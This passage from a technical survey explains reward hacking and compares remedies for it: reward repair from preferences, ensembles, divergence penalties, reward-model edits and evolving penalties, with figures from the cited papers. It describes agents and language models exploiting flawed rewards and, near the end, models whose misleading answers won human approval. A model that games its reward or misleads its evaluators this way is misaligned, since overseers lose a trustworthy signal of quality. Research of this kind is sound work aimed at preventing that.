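Fresh labelling requires people to be available throughout training, and the program has to refit the reward and retrain the agent after each batch. Progress can also be erratic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this remedy with simulated labels on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. In the first 1,800 comparisons, the run that visited more tomato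 squares always won, so the learned reward counted every step onto a tomato square, and the robot stayed at a single tomato. Later labels corrected this, but performance kept rising and falling from batch to batch. Without the true reward, a team would have to inspect each new agent to know when to stop.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer labels, preference-based reward repair (PBRR). It starts from a reward that a person has written and learns only a correction *g*:

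r̂(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

This saves labels if the hand-written reward is right about most steps and badly wrong about a few. In each round, an agent trains on the corrected reward. A labeller then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or a program that imitates a few demonstrations. Finally, a neural network learns *g* from all the labels so far by minimising

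preference loss of r_hand + g
+ λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs that r_hand ranks correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that r_hand ranks wrongly

where g(τ) is the sum of the corrections along a run. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second discourages changes to runs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly.

The third part controls how the fit corrects a wrong ranking. Suppose a hand-written delivery reward gives +0.5 per step in mud, so that 50 steps in mud beat run B by 17 points. The fit could lower the reward for each mud step by a little more than 0.34, or it could raise run B's total by a little more than 17, for instance by adding just over 8.5 to each of its two road steps. But each road step would then be worth about 7.5, and the robot would drive around on the road forever. The third part penalises changes to the reward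 of the preferred run, here run B, so the fit lowers the mud reward instead. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the labels can still raise the reward where the hand-written one was too low.

Comparing the agent with a reference policy also matters. The method in *Residual Reward Models* also learns a correction, but by comparing the agent's runs with one another. In the tomato world, the hand-written reward function also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Every run therefore went to the sprinkler, and the preferred runs were those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid.

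### Results on four tasks

The tomato world is the oldest of the four test tasks. The other three come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of increasing capacity on flawed hand-written rewards. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly as capacity increased.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent learns |
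|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | To keep strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | To save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Steering driverless cars onto a motorway | Pays for average speed | To block the slip road so that motorway traffic flows freely |
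| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | To stay at the sprinkler |

After two rounds of labels, PBRR did substantially better on three of the tasks than every alternative, including rewards learned from scratch with fresh labels. On the traffic task it only matched learning from scratch. In a rerun with nine repeats per method, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic.

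A round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. This is less work than it sounds, because PBRR compares every sampled run of the agent with every sampled run of the reference policy. The 361 comparisons involve only 38 different runs, and the 6,241 involve 158. However, all the labels were simulated, and PBRR did worse in the tomato task when the researchers doubled the noise, which would, for example, lower the chance of labelling a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

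PBRR needs a hand-written reward that contains some information about the task. When it started from a random network instead, it failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less, and even a randomly initialised policy gave similar results.

A poor reference policy weakens the guarantee. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions including error-free labels, once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. It may still be far from the best. If the reference robot never delivers anything, a delivery by a needlessly long route always beats it. If the hand-written reward also ranks the long route above the reference run, the labels agree with that reward, and the loss discourages any further correction.

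The researchers also trained new agents on the frozen, repaired rewards. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, these agents were nearly optimal when trained for as long as the agents used in the repair. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made performance worse in the insulin task. The labelled runs had all come from agents with the shorter training, so the labels probably didn't cover what agents do after longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This avoids the remaining errors in the reward but doesn't remove them, and it is little help to someone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm.

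### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted to the same labels, like the five networks that McKinney and colleagues averaged. It needs no extra labels. A program can also treat disagreement among the models as a sign that a response is unfamiliar, which is a practical version of the pessimism in the offline proofs.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score (worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty weighting). Suppose one response gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another gets 2 from every model. The first response has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, although four of the five models score it lower. The second response scores higher under the worst case, 2 to 1, and under uncertainty weighting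 with λ = 0.5, 2 to −2.5, because the first response's scores have a variance of 10.24.

The test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. To imitate disagreement between people, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest score or weighting by uncertainty did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the mean score did when labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

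In reinforcement learning, the two cautious ways of combining reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it throughout the 3,000 training steps without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance. The KL penalty therefore looks more useful here than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where it worked like early stopping.

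*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation needed to run several reward models by giving one network three output layers, each of which produces its own score. In the paper's test, this design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, but no number of models can bring it below 1. The shared part also causes no disagreement between models, so taking the worst case or weighting by uncertainty doesn't correct it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges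 to the one that suits the biased average reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such errors in practice. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which takes less compute. But even separately pretrained models shared some error patterns, and language models continued to exploit them.

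### Keeping the agent near known behaviour

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and penalises the agent for moving away from a base policy whose behaviour people already know. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the two policies choose in each state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty should compare how often the policies visit each state, because small changes in action can add up.

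Suppose a robot on a 1,000-step patrol can slip into a pond at any step and can't get out. Under the base policy, it has a 0.01% chance of slipping at each step and spends about 5% of its time in the pond on average. Under a new policy, the chance is 1% and it spends 90% of its time in the pond. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.04 per step on land and zero in the pond, but the KL divergence between how they divide their time between land and pond is 2.4.

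Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, the new policy's average of

(visits under the new policy / visits under the base policy) − 1

If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, this expression is 99, while the logarithm used in the KL divergence is 4.6. The χ² divergence therefore penalises rare states much more heavily.

Their theorem applies to any reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. A learned reward should satisfy this if it predicts well on labelled runs from that policy. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

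true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ]

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the learned gain is 3. At χ² = 16, the true gain is at least 0.75. At χ² = 36, the lower bound is −0.75, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. If the agent reaches states that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the theorem provides no useful bound.

Because nobody can count visits to continuous states, Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and estimate the divergence from its output. They tested the penalties on a tomato world, a language model and the tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The table gives the median true return over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

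| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. But in the insulin task, the penalty on actions didn't improve on the base policy, while the penalty on visits closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

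Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty, and the figures are for those weights. Penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor choice would matter less. Their main weakness is that the agent can't move far from the base policy even when it should. In the pandemic task, no penalty brought the agent close to the return possible with the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that PBRR outperformed penalties on visits, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalties' settings. The reference policies in their tests were often weak.

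For a language model that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The model scored 16.9 with a χ² penalty and 16.8 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.4 for the base policy and 9.2 without a penalty. The difference between χ² and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

### Removing known exploits

If a team already has examples of an exploit, it can try to make the reward model ignore it. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, do this without any training. A typical reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers *h*, and its final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, w · h. For each type of exploit, HARVE takes pairs in which the model wrongly prefers the exploiting response to a good one. The average difference between their lists, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *v*. For a single direction, the edit is

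w_new = w − α (w · v) v

Suppose *h* has only two entries, correctness and polish, with weights of 1 and 2. An exploit moves *h* in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), losing correctness and gaining polish, which raises the reward by 1. With α = 1, the weights become 1.6 and 1.2, and the exploit no longer changes the reward. With α = 1.25, the weights become 1.75 and 1, and the exploit lowers the reward by 0.25. When there are several exploits, HARVE removes the part of *w* that lies in the space spanned by all their directions.

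The researchers tested eight public reward models on pairs with 13 types of exploit, including invented legal authorities and missing caveats. They then edited each model to counter the three or four types it handled worst in law, policy and compliance. On new pairs of these types, the models preferred the good response 62% of the time before the edit and 86% after it, averaged over the paper's main table. The paper's introduction gives a slightly smaller gain of 21 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached 70%. On the remaining types, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

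HARVE needs only about 20 example pairs for each type of exploit. But Liu and colleagues did not train a language model on any of the edited rewards. Their results are a form of held-out accuracy, which often fails to predict what happens in training. A policy might also find exploits in directions the edit did not change.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for exploits while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one habit to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the response loses 0.5 points for each habit found. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it.

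This remedy was tested on mental health counselling, with a reward learned from psychologists' preferences, and on story writing. With the learned reward alone, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A language model scored quality on separate benchmarks.

| | Counselling (1 to 6), peak | Counselling, end | Stories (0 to 100), peak | Stories, end |
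|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline. The same model proposed the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but the gains were at least as large when two other models rescored the counselling conversations.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the discovered habits could be used to fix the reward model permanently. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing one response that triggered no penalty and another that triggered at least one penalty, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which was 78.6% compared with 78.5% before. Quality again rose and then fell during training while the learned reward kept rising, and most of the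 exploits were new.

This result is a reason to be cautious about one-off corrections, but it doesn't show that fresh human labels would fail in the same way, because no person judged the new pairs. The preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could have reinforced any exploit that wasn't yet on the list.

### Costs and evidence compared

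| Remedy | New labels | Needs a good reference policy? | Evidence with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | A batch in every round | No | People labelled Atari and robot clips during training |
| PBRR | 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round | No, but needs an informative hand-written reward | None; simulated labels |
| Ensembles | None | No | None in Coste and colleagues' test; a gold model supplied the labels |
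| Penalty on visits | None | Yes | None; the researchers knew the true reward or used a gold model |
| HARVE | About 20 pairs per type of exploit | No | Lawyers and law students helped prepare the pairs; no policy trained on the result |
| Evolving penalties | None from people | No | Human preferences supplied the reward; language models judged the results |

The last column matters most for fresh labels and PBRR, which assume that labellers recognise an exploit when they see it. A simulated labeller computes its labels from the true reward, so no exploit can deceive it, although its labels may be noisy. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people approved more of the models' answers after training, even though the answers were hardly more correct. Fresh labels from those people would have rewarded the misleading answers again.
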